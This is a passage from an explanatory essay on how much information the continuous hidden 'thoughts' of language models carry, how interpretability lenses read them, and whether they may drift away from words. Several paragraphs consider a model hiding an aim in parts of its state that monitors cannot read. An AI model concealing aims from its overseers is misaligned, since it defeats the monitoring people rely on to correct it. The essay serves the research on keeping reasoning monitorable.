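| 25 words, in no particular order | 1,840 |
| The top ten words, in order | 937 |
| The top word | 94 |

The figure of 25 comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found about that many lens directions active at once in Claude's middle layers. Here it only indicates the scale, since GPT-2's thoughts may differ.

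Networks can use only a small part of the nominal capacity. Many of the 65,536 patterns of a 16-bit number represent values that never occur in a given layer. Later layers also have to respond in nearly the same way to nearly identical vectors, so tiny differences can't carry much meaning. A standard formula gives the capacity of a number with signal strength S and noise N as ½ · log₂(1 + S/N) bits. The thoughts could carry 2,304 bits if signal and noise were equally strong, but only 317 if the signal were a tenth as strong as the noise. Numbers that vary together carry even less, because the second one mostly repeats the first.

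The task also requires little information. GPT-2's written reasoning on GSM8k averages 31 tokens, which can carry at most about 484 bits and in practice carry far fewer, because most of that text is predictable. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic task, each value is between 0 and 49 and takes under 6 bits, yet on long chains the thoughts represented only the last one or two values.

If a model computes its thoughts by a fixed rule, they can't contain more information than the question and the weights, because anyone who has both can recompute them. Reading the thoughts is still worthwhile because they may hold results that would be laborious to work out. Any hidden aim in such a model must come from the question or the weights. A recurrent state can contain information from text that a monitor never saw, and in Nvidia's Mamba-2 8B it has a nominal capacity of about 940 million bits.

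A hidden state with a small capacity could still hold a hidden aim. Choosing one of 1,000 known aims takes 10 bits, and choosing between speed and fuel takes one. The 94 decoded bits are more than enough to name an aim, if the decoded words happen to express it. The unread part could hold many such choices, even if only a hundredth of it is usable.

### Whether future vectors will stay close to words

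Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current continuous-thought models largely follow interpretable processes, and Gurnee and colleagues offer a reason to expect this to continue. A language model can act only by producing words, so its layers can use an intermediate result more easily if the format is already aligned with the model's vocabulary. They found the same kind of word-like content in a model trained only to predict text, before any training as an assistant. They also predict that models that generate images might develop a visual counterpart. On their account, readability therefore depends on what a model has to output.

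One might instead expect vectors to drift away from words once no written reasoning guides their training, because if training rewards only the final answer, any internal code that gives the right answer is equally good. Liang and Pan's experiment without the text-based parts of CODI's training also suggests such drift, though their network was tiny and the task was synthetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe connect the worry about unreadable thoughts to Korbak and colleagues (2025), who call for keeping reasoning in text so that people can monitor it.

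The logit lens reads Ouro's hidden states well where training requires them to be in word form, and less well in between. Wang and Reid measured a difference of only 0.1 nats between the logit lens reading and the final prediction at the end of the third loop. One layer before the end of the last loop, 47 layers later, the difference is 0.8 nats, and the top word agrees in only 71% of cases. The Jacobian lens could read "Italy" even from the states in between.

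Both sides rely on models that learned from large amounts of text, and the Coconut and CODI models also learned from written solutions. The reinforcement learning in Kshirsagar's chess model could have tested for drift, but the model barely needed its thoughts. A clearer test would be to take a model that depends on its thoughts, continue training it on answers alone, and check at regular intervals whether its partial results can still be read and whether changing them still changes the answer as predicted. If the partial results became harder to read but interventions at the original positions kept working, the drift would be in their format, not in the computation.

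Developers could also train a model with text without making it write out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through tasks, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on a reply that applied ethical principles to the situation. In later tasks without the question, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its hidden states, and it behaved better. Deleting 63 directions for such words raised its score on a deception benchmark from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing part of the improvement.

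*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) applies a similar idea to continuous thoughts in a model that answers questions about images. It trains the thoughts with one loss on the answer and another on a written chain of thought. The second loss encourages thoughts that can be converted into text, but the model could still produce a fluent explanation from the image and the question alone. One could test this by replacing a thought with one from another problem and seeing whether the explanation and the answer change together.
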